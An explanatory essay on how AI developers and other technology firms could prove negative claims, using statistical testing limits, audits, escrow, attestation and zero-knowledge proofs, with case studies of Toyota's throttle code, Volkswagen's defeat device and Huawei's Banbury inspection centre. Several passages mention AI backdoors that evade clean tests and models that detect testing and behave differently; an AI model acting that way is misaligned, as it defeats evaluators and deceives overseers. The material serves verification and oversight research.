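# How an accused AI developer can prove that its system does not do what is alleged

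## What it takes to prove that a system does not do something

A negative claim about a technology is a claim that a system does not do, contain or allow something, or that its maker did not do something while building it. Carmakers, telecoms suppliers and app companies have had to defend such claims for years. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have to do the same, because critics, rivals and governments accuse them of hiding kill switches, training models on forbidden data, copying competitors' models, keeping users' data and shipping models that act against their users. Outsiders learn little from a denial, because a guilty company would issue the same one as an innocent company.

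Evidence for a negative is also harder to produce than evidence for a positive. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues on how states could check one another's compliance with AI treaties, calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it lacks one, it may have to hand over a large amount of evidence of various kinds, and doubts may remain. For example, it can give a credible account of what a known research team does and still struggle to show that no other team exists. Companies are in the same position. Monitoring a device for a thousand days without seeing it send data to its maker does not prove that it never will, although a single captured transmission would prove that it does.

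### Bounding the claim

No number of examples can prove that a system never does something, because "never" also covers cases that nobody has examined. A company can prove a negative by listing every place where the thing could be and checking them all. That works only if the list is finite and complete, so an accused company usually has to narrow its claim until such a list exists. For example, it could replace "Our product has no remote access", which is too broad to prove, with "This copy, on this network, has accepted no outside connection since 1 March". The narrower claim is provable, at least in principle, because someone can identify the copy, monitor the cables and read the logs for the period.

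However, a company that proves the bounded claim has proved less than the accuser asked for. The accuser can accept the claim and still reply that the switch will arrive with the next update, or that other customers received a different copy.

A bounded claim also needs an agreed description of the forbidden thing. A California bill, A.B. 412, would require AI developers to identify and disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that compliance is practically impossible, in part because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of such works. If he is right, a developer with perfect records of its training data still could not say which entries were copyrighted. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, define verifiable claims as falsifiable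 statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely, and they concede that some important claims do not meet this definition.

According to Harack and colleagues, arms inspectors approach this problem by starting with declarations. A state lists its sites, people and activities, which gives inspectors concrete claims to test. They also look for omissions and inconsistencies, which both uncovers and deters cheating. If an activity requires something that exists in a known, finite quantity, such as computing power, inspectors can track its use. The more of it they trace to permitted activities, the less remains for anything hidden. This is the idea behind compute accounting. Secretly manufactured chips would be missing from the total, but a country that spends heavily on declared chips has less money and talent left to make secret ones.

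### Four kinds of allegation

Allegations against technology companies fall into four kinds, and each is harder to disprove than the one before.

The easiest allegations to settle concern who can reach a system. A buyer may suspect that a chip contains a remote kill switch, or that the supplier has left itself a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour or means of access that only a particular trigger or key activates. A skilled engineer can hide either one well, but the buyer often has the product and can disconnect it, record its traffic or take it apart.

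That advantage disappears when the allegation is about what runs on the company's servers. Users who suspect a company of storing their conversations can see only the requests they send and the answers they receive. The company owns the machines, can change the software between requests, and could show an inspector one server while using another to handle users' requests. It therefore has to prove both that the software does not do what is alleged and that its servers are running that software.

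When the allegation is about training, the disputed event is in the past. A model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model behaves, contain no list of the texts used in training. An investigator therefore has to rely on the accused company's own records, and if the company left a training run unrecorded, its records of other runs will not reveal it.

Allegations about a model's behaviour are the hardest to disprove. A company's training history consists of a finite number of runs on a finite number of chips, but the possible inputs to a language model are practically unlimited, and any of them might trigger the alleged behaviour. Having the weights does not settle the matter, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers what a model will do with every input. This ranking is rough, and it applies to claims that a model never does something. If a model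 is accused of insulting one user in ten, a tester can refute the accusation in an afternoon.

### The rule of three

Testers cannot try every input, so they try a sample. If the sample contains no failures, statistics can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that would still produce no failures one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

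In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use the rule when reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI. A model that gives no harmful answer to 520 test prompts, the size of one widely used public test set, has a harm rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. That bound still allows up to 5,700 harmful answers per million. The table uses Kaur's figures to show the chance that such a test misses a real fault and the number of trials needed to reduce that chance to 5%.

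| True failure rate | Chance that 520 trials show no failure | Trials needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Testing is thus good evidence that a system has no common faults, but very poor evidence that it has no rare ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that the public often sends a model orders of magnitude more queries than its testers did, so a fault too rare to appear in testing can still appear many times in use.

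Even these figures overstate what the tests show, because they assume independent trials, and test authors write many prompts as variations on a few templates. Kaur estimates that 520 prompts in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

More fundamentally, the bound holds only for conditions like those tested. Kaur argues that if a harm occurs only on a kind of input that is almost absent from the test but common in real use, a clean test places no limit on the harm in use, unless someone can justify an assumption linking test conditions to real use. A backdoor is one example, because a million clean trials without the trigger phrase bound the failure rate only on inputs without it.

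A more thorough search can strengthen a negative result, as a larger test can. Medical reviewers face the same problem with drug trials, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells them to ask of any "zero events" how thorough the detection was, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. Kaur gives the example of an investigation that would find the fault 90% of the time in a faulty model and raise a false alarm 10% of the time in a sound one. If it finds nothing, that result is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary test for a one-in-a-thousand harm. To claim the 90% detection rate, however, the investigators must first try their method on a model that they know has the fault, and almost no laboratory reports having done so.

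### Coverage, identity and independence

The value of any such evidence depends on three questions. One is coverage, or whether the evidence covers every place where the alleged thing could be. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries. If 99% of a city's population truthfully report none, burglary there is at least rare, but the same answer from only 10% means much less. In a corporate dispute, the accused party often chooses which part of the evidence to show.

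Identity is whether the system inspected is the system in use. Software is easy to substitute, and companies update AI models often enough that a good inspection can go out of date by accident. Researchers at a May 2026 meeting on verification gave much attention to proving which version of a model is running. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' account, this appears feasible with current methods and would let a user check whether the running model is the one that outsiders evaluated or a modified one.

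An independent checker can report an unwelcome finding without the accused company's consent. At AI companies, it has often been doubtful that checkers could do this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results, and usually grant access to non-public material through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

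A strong answer to one question does not make up for a weak answer to another. For example, even an honest and exhaustive inspection proves nothing about the system in question if the inspectors examined a different program.

### Mechanisms and tools

Companies that try to prove a negative draw on four families of mechanism: third-party audit, escrow, attestation and structured transparency.

In an audit, outside experts examine a company's systems and records and report whether its claims hold. How much they can conclude depends on their level of access. Black-box access only lets them query the system, while white-box access lets them inspect its code, weights or internal workings. They may also be given training records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues sort audits of frontier developers, whose AI is at or near the state of the art, into four levels of assurance. Auditors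 can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and in January 2026 the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. This is a problem for an accused developer, because the accuser usually alleges deception. Audit findings may also become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

Escrow means depositing code or weights with a third party, who inspects or releases them on agreed conditions. The company cannot alter the deposited copy, but someone still has to show that it matches the one in use. A hash commitment helps with this. The company runs a file through a mathematical function that produces a short digital fingerprint, and publishes or deposits the fingerprint in advance. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the fingerprint to check whether the file has changed, but cannot tell from the fingerprint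 whether the original file produced the alleged behavior.

Attestation is a statement, signed by hardware, that identifies the software running on it. It is directly relevant to the system's identity, and it requires an outsider to trust the company that designed the chip and manages its keys instead of the company that operates the machine.

Structured transparency lets an outsider learn the answer to an agreed question and little else. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its general form, defining a system as having this property to the extent that it enforces rules, set beforehand, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. One of the paper's examples involves a negative claim: a bomb-sniffing dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its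 contents.

Trask and colleagues break the aim into five parts and explain them with a letter. The envelope provides input privacy by keeping the carrier from reading the contents. For output privacy, the writer leaves out anything the recipient should not be able to infer. The signature provides input verification by tying the contents to a source, and the wax seal provides output verification by showing that nobody tampered with the letter on the way. Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement, as when the letter travels in a safe that only the recipient can open. Escrow is a form of flow governance. An accused company cares most about the privacy parts and its accuser about the verification parts. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the two are in tension.

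They identify three obstacles. Whoever receives information can copy and misuse it. Information also comes in bundles. A doorman who needs only a person's age also sees the name and address on their driver's licence, and a birth date cut out of the card would convince nobody. A trusted third party can solve these first two problems, but then someone has to oversee the third party.

Zero-knowledge proofs can partly replace the third party. Such a proof establishes that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, an online essay, describes a physical version, a 2014 protocol from Princeton in which inspectors pass neutrons through a warhead they already trust and through one awaiting dismantlement, and learn whether the two match without measuring the secret design of either. For AI, computing such proofs has historically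 been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model itself, although researchers have been narrowing the gap. The proof also covers only the data that goes into it, and the essay acknowledges that if the accused picks that data, they can cherry-pick it or supply decoys.

### Who has to prove it

In court, the accuser usually carries the burden of proof, which gives the accused an advantage. This can hold even when the accused brings the case. In January 2014, a company that had licensed a patent was seeking a declaration that its products did not infringe it, and the US Supreme Court unanimously left the burden with the patent holder (SCOTUSblog, *Medtronic, Inc. v. Mirowski Family Ventures, LLC*). The Court reasoned that the patent holder is better placed to point out where and how a product infringes, and that the other side would otherwise have to "negate every conceivable infringement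 theory" (quoted in Courthouse News).

That reasoning favors the accuser when only the developer has the relevant information. An author who suspects that a model learned from her book cannot see the training data, but the developer can. A proposed French law would therefore presume that AI developers had used protected works. *Présomption d'utilisation* (Journal du Net, 2026) objects that the law would demand an impossible negative proof and multiply lawsuits. Whether the proof is possible depends on whether the developer logged every source during training, since it cannot recreate the log afterwards. Yet a developer that wins under the ordinary rule may still not be cleared, because a court can find an allegation unproven without finding it false.

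Regulators can require evidence before anyone has proved harm. In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulatory requirements call for the rule of three when trials show no case of a feared side effect, so the manufacturer has to state how common the effect could still be. How much evidence is enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is safe and regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times worse than a needless delay. This regulator should require 915 trials without harm to distinguish a harm rate of one in 100 from one in 200, and 92,097 to distinguish one in 10,000 from one in 20,000.

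Customers aren't bound by rules of evidence and can leave because of a suspicion. They have some reason to discount a developer's word because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one for less money. Some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by excluding AI-related harms from coverage altogether.

*Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* argues that if a check demonstrably reveals nothing that a company has a legitimate reason to hide, refusing it amounts to a confession. Few available checks meet that condition. The essay's leading example is a cloud provider proving in zero knowledge that it does not train on customers' data, but one commenter doubted that this was practical given the volume of data. Another pointed out that a sufficiently wary organisation will see any outsider with access as a security risk. Refusal can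 have motives unrelated to the allegation. For example, Harack and colleagues recount that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would show foreign powers how his security apparatus worked.

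## Toyota and Volkswagen: what reviews of car software could rule out

In 2010 Toyota let US government engineers read the software that controlled the throttles of its cars. Drivers had complained for years of unintended acceleration, in which a car speeds up without the driver pressing the pedal. Toyota had already recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States for two mechanical faults: some accelerator pedals stuck, and floor mats could trap others. Critics suspected that the electronics were also to blame. Toyota denied this, so it had to defend a claim that a computer program did not do something.

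### NASA's search for a cause

The suspicion arose because Toyota changed how the accelerator pedal controlled the throttle valve, which sets engine power by regulating airflow. In older cars, a mechanical linkage connected the two. Starting with the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the linkage with sensors on the pedal, a computer that calculated how far to open the valve, and a motor that opened it. An error in any of these parts could, in principle, open the throttle without the driver pressing the pedal.

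After hearings in February 2010, members of Congress asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, to investigate. NHTSA asked for help from NASA engineers, who had experience investigating failures in spacecraft and aircraft. The study took ten months. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) lists 33 engineers and scientists on the team. The team had unrestricted access to the design, the circuit diagrams and the source code, the human-readable form of the program. NHTSA also bought the team six Camrys from owners who had complained.

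The team spent about four of the ten months on the code, from mid-April to mid-August 2010. According to NASA's software appendix, Toyota wanted to keep the code confidential, so the engineers worked in two offices Toyota controlled, on computers it supplied, and agreed not to take code or design documents away. They encrypted their own tools and intermediate results because the machines were Toyota's. They made more than 100 formal requests for information. Each evening Toyota's staff in California passed the requests to colleagues in Japan, who worked on them overnight, and the company flew in specialists for a week or two at a time.

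NASA used several methods because each tends to catch different errors. Its engineers ran three analysis programs that scanned the code for common mistakes without running it. They checked selected parts of the software with model checking, in which a computer explores every possible sequence of events in a logical model of the program. If the computer finishes without finding a violation, it has proved the model correct, but the real program may differ from the model. The engineers also simulated the throttle controls and exposed the six cars to radio waves several times stronger than certification tests require. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.

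The team first assumed that a flaw existed and worked out what kind would fit the complaints. The typical complaint described an acceleration that lasted for seconds or minutes, left no fault code in the car's computer and did not happen again. NASA identified two hypothetical electronic failures that might fit. In one, two separate electrical faults in the pedal sensors would together imitate a driver pressing the pedal. The engineers found one of these two faults in a pedal from a complainant's car. It was a short circuit caused by a tin whisker, a metal crystal that can grow from a tin-coated surface. They found no sign in warranty records that such faults were common, and they found no such fault in the six cars.

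The other possibility was a software malfunction that opened the throttle, kept fuel and ignition working normally and left no trace. NASA searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a path to such a malfunction and found none. It concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had described. It also warned that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could prove a modern car's electronics and software free of errors, so the absence of proof against Toyota's system "does not vindicate the system".

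When the U.S. Department of Transportation released the results in February 2011, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood left out the warning and said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." In the same release, NASA's principal engineer on the study said only that NASA had found no evidence of such a cause. By December 2012, Toyota (2012) was saying that "multiple independent evaluations" had confirmed the safety of its throttle system.

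Toyota's own testing was too limited to rule out a rare electronic fault. The company reported about 35 million miles of testing on complete systems between 2005 and 2010. According to NASA, drivers typically reported unintended acceleration about once in 1.4 billion miles. If an electronic fault occurred at that rate, 35 million miles of testing would have a 97.5% chance of missing it. By the rule of three, testers would need about 4.2 billion miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was lower. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who had already testified against Toyota in court, estimated in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014) that the company did perhaps one or two hours of testing per vehicle produced, while customers would drive each car for thousands of times as long.

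Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm critical of the investigation, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how NASA's engineers had reached their conclusions.

### The same code in court

People suing Toyota later obtained the right to have their own experts read the code. One of the cases, *Bookout v. Toyota*, concerned a crash in Oklahoma in September 2007, when Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry failed to stop. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. NASA had concentrated on the same model and year.

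Michael Barr, a consultant on embedded software (software built into machines), led the plaintiffs' review. According to Barr's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he and his team of seven engineers started work in January 2012 in a secure room in Maryland. They had the code for about 18 months, under confidentiality agreements, and Barr's report ran to more than 800 pages. They built on NASA's review and did work that NASA had lacked time for, including examining the operating system, running parts of the software in a simulator and testing its failures in real Camrys.

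Barr's slides for the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, explained how he thought the throttle could fail. The main processor ran 24 programs, or tasks, and the operating system kept a record in memory of which ones should be running. Changing a single bit of that record could stop a task. One task, which the public court papers call Task X because its name was confidential, calculated how far to open the throttle. If Task X stopped, another task would keep driving the throttle motor using the last value Task X had calculated, and the accelerator pedal would have no effect.

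The computer had protections against failures, but Barr argued that they would not reliably work in this case. Task X itself contained all five emergency modes that NASA had described, so they would stop if it died. A watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when its software stops responding, could not detect the death of most tasks. In one vehicle test with the cruise control set to 68 miles per hour, the car accelerated past 90 after the task died, and no protection acted for 30 seconds.

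For this to happen on the road, something had to corrupt the memory. Cosmic rays and electrical faults occasionally flip bits in any computer. NASA had counted error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs such changes, among the system's defences, but the main processor of the 2005 Camry had none. Koopman cites trial testimony that NASA believed it was there apparently because Toyota had said so. The engineers could not observe what was happening inside the engine computer's hardware, so they relied partly on Toyota's description of it.

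Software errors could corrupt memory too. A program keeps temporary data in an area called the stack, and if the stack overflows, it overwrites the memory next to it. Toyota had told NASA that the software would use at most 1,688 of the 4,096 bytes available, or 41%. Barr calculated 94%, before allowing for recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions. He said Toyota had omitted about 350 functions and the operating system's own use of the stack. NASA had noticed that Toyota's calculation could not account for recursion. It traced one recursive loop by hand but reported that others remained unanalysed.

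The review also did not cover the software on the monitor chip, a second processor that checked the main one, because NASA never received the source code. A Toyota engineer testified in 2012 that Toyota had not received it either, because a supplier had written it. Barr's team did read the code and concluded that the chip would not detect every failure of the main processor. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) pointed out that Toyota's executives had meanwhile assured Congress and NHTSA that the engine software could not be the cause.

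In October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which could have led to punitive damages, but the parties settled before the jury could consider them. The verdict came on a Thursday, and they had settled before sunrise on Friday, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013). This was the first jury to blame unintended acceleration on Toyota's electronics and, according to Barr, the only one so far to have heard evidence about software defects. Two weeks before the verdict, Toyota had won a case in Los Angeles in which the plaintiffs argued that a Camry was defective because it lacked a system that let the brake override the accelerator (Toyota, 2013).

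### What neither side proved

Toyota said in a statement printed by Latin Post (2013) that it "strongly disagree[d] with the verdict", and promised to keep defending its products in court. Its lawyer had argued that Bookout pressed the accelerator by mistake and reached the brake too late. Its software expert told the jury that no realistic fault in the throttle system explained the crash, and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure.

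Barr acknowledged that he could not identify with complete certainty which software defect had caused the crash. The car kept no record of software errors, and restarting it would erase the evidence. NASA had also noted the lack of error records, and found that the 2005 Camry's event recorder stored no data from before a crash. The plaintiffs therefore relied on circumstantial evidence. Inspectors had found no mechanical fault, photographs showed no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal, and 150 feet of skid marks suggested that Bookout had been braking against an open throttle. In a civil trial, the plaintiffs had to show only that a software failure was more likely than not.

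Barr's explanation also depended on where Bookout's foot was. If Task X died and the driver then pressed the brake, the monitor chip could detect a mismatch between the two processors and cut engine power. If her foot was already on the brake when the task died, this protection would act only after she lifted it completely. Barr argued that many drivers who pump the brakes never fully release the pedal, which is plausible, but the car had recorded neither the position of her foot nor the state of Task X. His team had shown that the task's death could cause unintended acceleration, but that it died that day remained an inference.

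Later investigations did not settle the matter. In May 2015 NHTSA turned down a request to investigate surging in Corollas from 2006 to 2010. Its notice, *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015), rejected Barr's argument that the engine computer could become overloaded and make the throttle stick. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, neither NHTSA's laboratory, nor Toyota, nor the computer's manufacturer could reproduce the fault or identify the conditions for it. But the Corolla that prompted the request had a computer from a different manufacturer and different software from Bookout's Camry, so failing to reproduce a fault in it is weak evidence about hers. In March 2016 NHTSA published its denial of another petition, which asked the agency to have Toyota correct alleged defects in its throttle software.

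The litigation continued after NASA's finding. In December 2012 Toyota agreed to a $1.6 billion settlement of a class action over its cars' lost value, while denying the claims. In 2014 it paid $1.2 billion to resolve a criminal investigation that concerned only what it had told customers about floor mats and sticking pedals. Neither payment shows that the software was faulty.

### Volkswagen's test mode

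The official test gave the wrong result for Volkswagen's diesel cars. The company sold them in the United States from the 2009 model year as meeting the limit on nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and contribute to smog. Regulators certified the cars based on laboratory tests, in which a driver follows a published schedule of speeds while the car's driven wheels turn on the rollers of a dynamometer. The procedure has to be repeatable because every manufacturer must meet the same limit under the same conditions, and this also makes it predictable.

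Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to work out whether an official test was under way. In a test on rollers, for example, the wheels turn quickly while nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls at full strength. In ordinary driving, it switched to a setting that made them less effective. Under US law, such a mechanism is a "defeat device".

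Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference without seeing any of the code. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned them to measure the emissions of modern diesel cars in ordinary use. In 2013 they put portable measuring equipment in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW, and drove them in Californian cities, on motorways and in the hills. Both Volkswagens met the limit for nitrogen oxides when tested on rollers, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, apart from some hilly driving, so it was hard to blame the equipment or to argue that no diesel could meet the standard outside a laboratory.

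The researchers published their results in May 2014, but they had not identified the cause of the excess pollution they found. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 began a recall that it said would fix the problem. California's regulators tested repaired cars in 2015 and found that emissions were still too high. They and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the discrepancy. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a defeat device. The EPA said the cars' emissions on the road were up to 40 times the limit, and Volkswagen later said that about 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software.

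The laboratory tests accurately measured how the cars behaved in the laboratory, but regulators wrongly treated the results as evidence of how the cars behaved on the road. Repeating the tests any number of times would not have revealed the mistake. The same problem arises with AI models that can recognise when they are being tested. After the scandal, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under unannounced driving conditions, and the European Union began to require emissions tests on the road.

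### Comparing the reviews

NASA had several months to study the main processor's code, but it lacked the monitor chip's code and left some recursive functions unanalysed. The official emissions test measured the right pollutant over too narrow a range of driving. The road study covered a much wider range but tested only three cars. Three cars were enough to disprove Volkswagen's claim but would not have been enough to prove it.

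Both cases also raised the question of whether the system being tested was the same as the one customers used. NASA took care to study the program that was in the car, and one of its test versions used the same compiled files as the 2005 Camry, except for the operating system. But NASA had an incorrect description of the memory on which that program ran. In Volkswagen's case, the laboratory had the right model of car with the right software, but still did not observe the behaviour that customers got. Matching a digital fingerprint of the program would not have helped, because the two settings were parts of the same program.

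NASA answered to NHTSA and could publish findings that Toyota disliked, but it relied on Toyota for workspace, computers and many of its facts. Barr's team had no reason to accept Toyota's account, and it found mistakes that NASA had missed. But it worked for people who stood to gain if it found defects, and its full report stayed within the court system, so other engineers could judge only the testimony and slides. The West Virginia researchers didn't need Volkswagen's consent or cooperation, because they could obtain the cars and measure the exhaust themselves.

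That difference helps explain how much time, staff and money each investigation required. NASA needed ten months and 33 specialists, and Barr's seven engineers had the code for a year and a half. The road study cost well under $100,000, although another 16 months passed between its publication and Volkswagen's admission. Reading source code is slower, but it can reveal a rare failure or hidden function that would never appear in a short drive, which is why governments have also relied on it in disputes over Huawei's and TikTok's software.

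## Huawei and TikTok: source code opened to inspectors or held by a third party

In 2010 Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, opened a laboratory in Oxfordshire where security-vetted staff would search the company's products for flaws and report them to the British government. Critics, above all in the US government, suspected that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy on networks or disable them, which Huawei denied. A decade later TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, faced similar suspicion and offered the US government a comparable arrangement, with the American software company Oracle as the inspector. Britain still ordered Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks, and Congress still passed a law to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it.

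### The laboratory in Banbury

BT, the largest British telecoms company, took on Huawei as a supplier in the mid-2000s. Officials did not tell ministers, which the government later admitted was a mistake. At first, BT managed the risk with help from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. When other operators began to buy Huawei equipment too, the government wanted an arrangement that covered all of them, and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010.

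Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff. According to Verdict, the minister responsible told a parliamentary committee in 2020 that Huawei had also funded the centre throughout. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had assumed that GCHQ ran it. After learning otherwise, the committee called in 2013 for GCHQ employees to take over, because a "self-policing arrangement" was unlikely to provide enough assurance or to be seen to provide it. The UK Government promised a review in its *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013).

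That review, the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), kept the centre's staff as Huawei employees because Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers that would have complicated access to the code for anyone outside the company. But the review gave GCHQ the lead in choosing the centre's senior staff and recommended an Oversight Board, which began work in early 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, later chaired the board. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments and telecoms companies.

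The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020, who needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. The NCSC approved the list of products to examine. When the staff found a flaw, they told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. The centre could withhold details from Huawei if a flaw was of national significance, as it did in 2019.

Each year the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence, but not the quality of its technical work or whether the whole arrangement was sensible. They found mostly small lapses. In 2019, for example, Huawei received three reports on low-impact issues before the government or the operators formally did. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) disclosed the more serious problem that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

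Still, the centre was able to report bad news. Year after year, the Board's members, including Huawei's own executive, unanimously approved published reports with findings that embarrassed the company.

### What the inspectors found

The inspectors found problems with the quality of Huawei's engineering. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre examined 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. The Board said it could give only "limited assurance" that the risks to national security were manageable in the long term.

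For example, the software for one Huawei 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, in four versions, along with 304 partial copies. OpenSSL is a free encryption library that many companies build into their products and have to keep up to date. A later release had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

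The inspectors also found misleading code. Huawei required programmers to use safe versions of certain functions that copy data in memory. In some places, programmers had redefined the safe function's name so that it called the unsafe one. Someone reading the rest of the program would think it used the safe function. The Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

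The NCSC nevertheless did not believe that the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. That judgement covered only the flaws the centre found and did not show that the equipment contained no backdoor. A deliberate backdoor can look exactly like a programming mistake, so one would be hard to spot in code with hundreds of mistakes. A spy might not even need to plant one, because anyone who knew about the existing flaws and could reach the equipment could exploit them. Huawei's poor engineering therefore made its denial harder to prove, whether or not it was true.

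Better code would have helped only up to a point. GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee from the start that telecoms equipment contained over a million lines of code, and that it was "just impossible" to go through that much and be sure of having found everything.

### From source code to equipment

Inspecting Huawei's source code, however thoroughly, could not on its own prove anything about the equipment in British networks. The operators installed a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code written by programmers. A dishonest supplier could show inspectors clean source code and ship a binary compiled from different code.

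To rule this out, inspectors need the complete source code, including every component from other companies, and the same compiler, version and settings that the supplier used. They then compile the code themselves and compare the result with the binary that the supplier released. Finally, they have to check that the equipment in the network is running that binary.

The comparison often fails even when nobody has cheated. Many compilers write the date or a folder name into their output, and some give different results depending on the machine's settings or the order in which they process files. Two builds of the same source code can then differ in thousands of places, and a malicious change of a few bytes could go unnoticed among them. A reproducible build removes this variation. The developer keeps the tools and settings constant and strips out the dates, so that anyone who repeats the process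 gets exactly the same file. Inspectors can then compare short fingerprints of the two files, and any difference needs an explanation.

The Banbury centre aimed for a slightly weaker standard, binary equivalence, which allows differences that inspectors can explain. It first tried to show equivalence in 2011. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *annual report 2020* (2020), the attempt failed because Huawei's head office had been sending the centre only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it from 2017.

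By 2018, after eight years of reading Huawei's code, the centre had matched one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because their networks could not meet its dependencies. When the centre investigated why the other products were so hard to match, it found that Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds and that some compilers gave inconsistent results. Components with the same version number sometimes had significantly different contents. The Board concluded that, until Huawei fixed its build process, nobody could be confident that the code the centre had read was the code running in British networks.

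Progress came late, but by the end of 2019 the centre had verified equivalence for eight product builds, and Huawei had promised to provide it for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was still treating each match as a special project for the British instead of a normal result of its build process. The work was also harder because Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station in 2019, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said all five came from a global product line, but the Board had no evidence of this and so could not rely on inspections in other countries.

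A matched build also leaves the compiler unexamined. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how someone could tamper with a compiler so that it inserted a backdoor into programs it compiled, including new versions of itself, without leaving a trace in the source code. If the supplier's compiler had been tampered with in this way, inspectors who used it would reproduce the backdoor and report a match. They can guard against this by rebuilding the compiler with an unrelated one, which adds to the work.

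### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

In January 2020 the British government still thought it could manage the risk. It barred Huawei and other "high risk" suppliers from the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and limited them to 35% of the access network, which connects phones to the masts.

In May 2020 the United States changed its export rules to stop manufacturers anywhere from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. The NCSC considered two ways Huawei could respond. Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' chips, a major engineering task that the NCSC did not trust it to do securely. Or it could try to replace American chip-making tools altogether, but the centre would then have to examine the new tools as well as the products. The NCSC thought that gaining confidence in such equipment would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

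The sanctions also threatened the centre's access to Huawei's technology. The centre was legally part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the US sanctions list, so Huawei might no longer be able to send it equipment, designs or binaries. The government had kept the centre inside Huawei in 2013 to protect that access. Huawei moved the centre into a separate company in November 2020.

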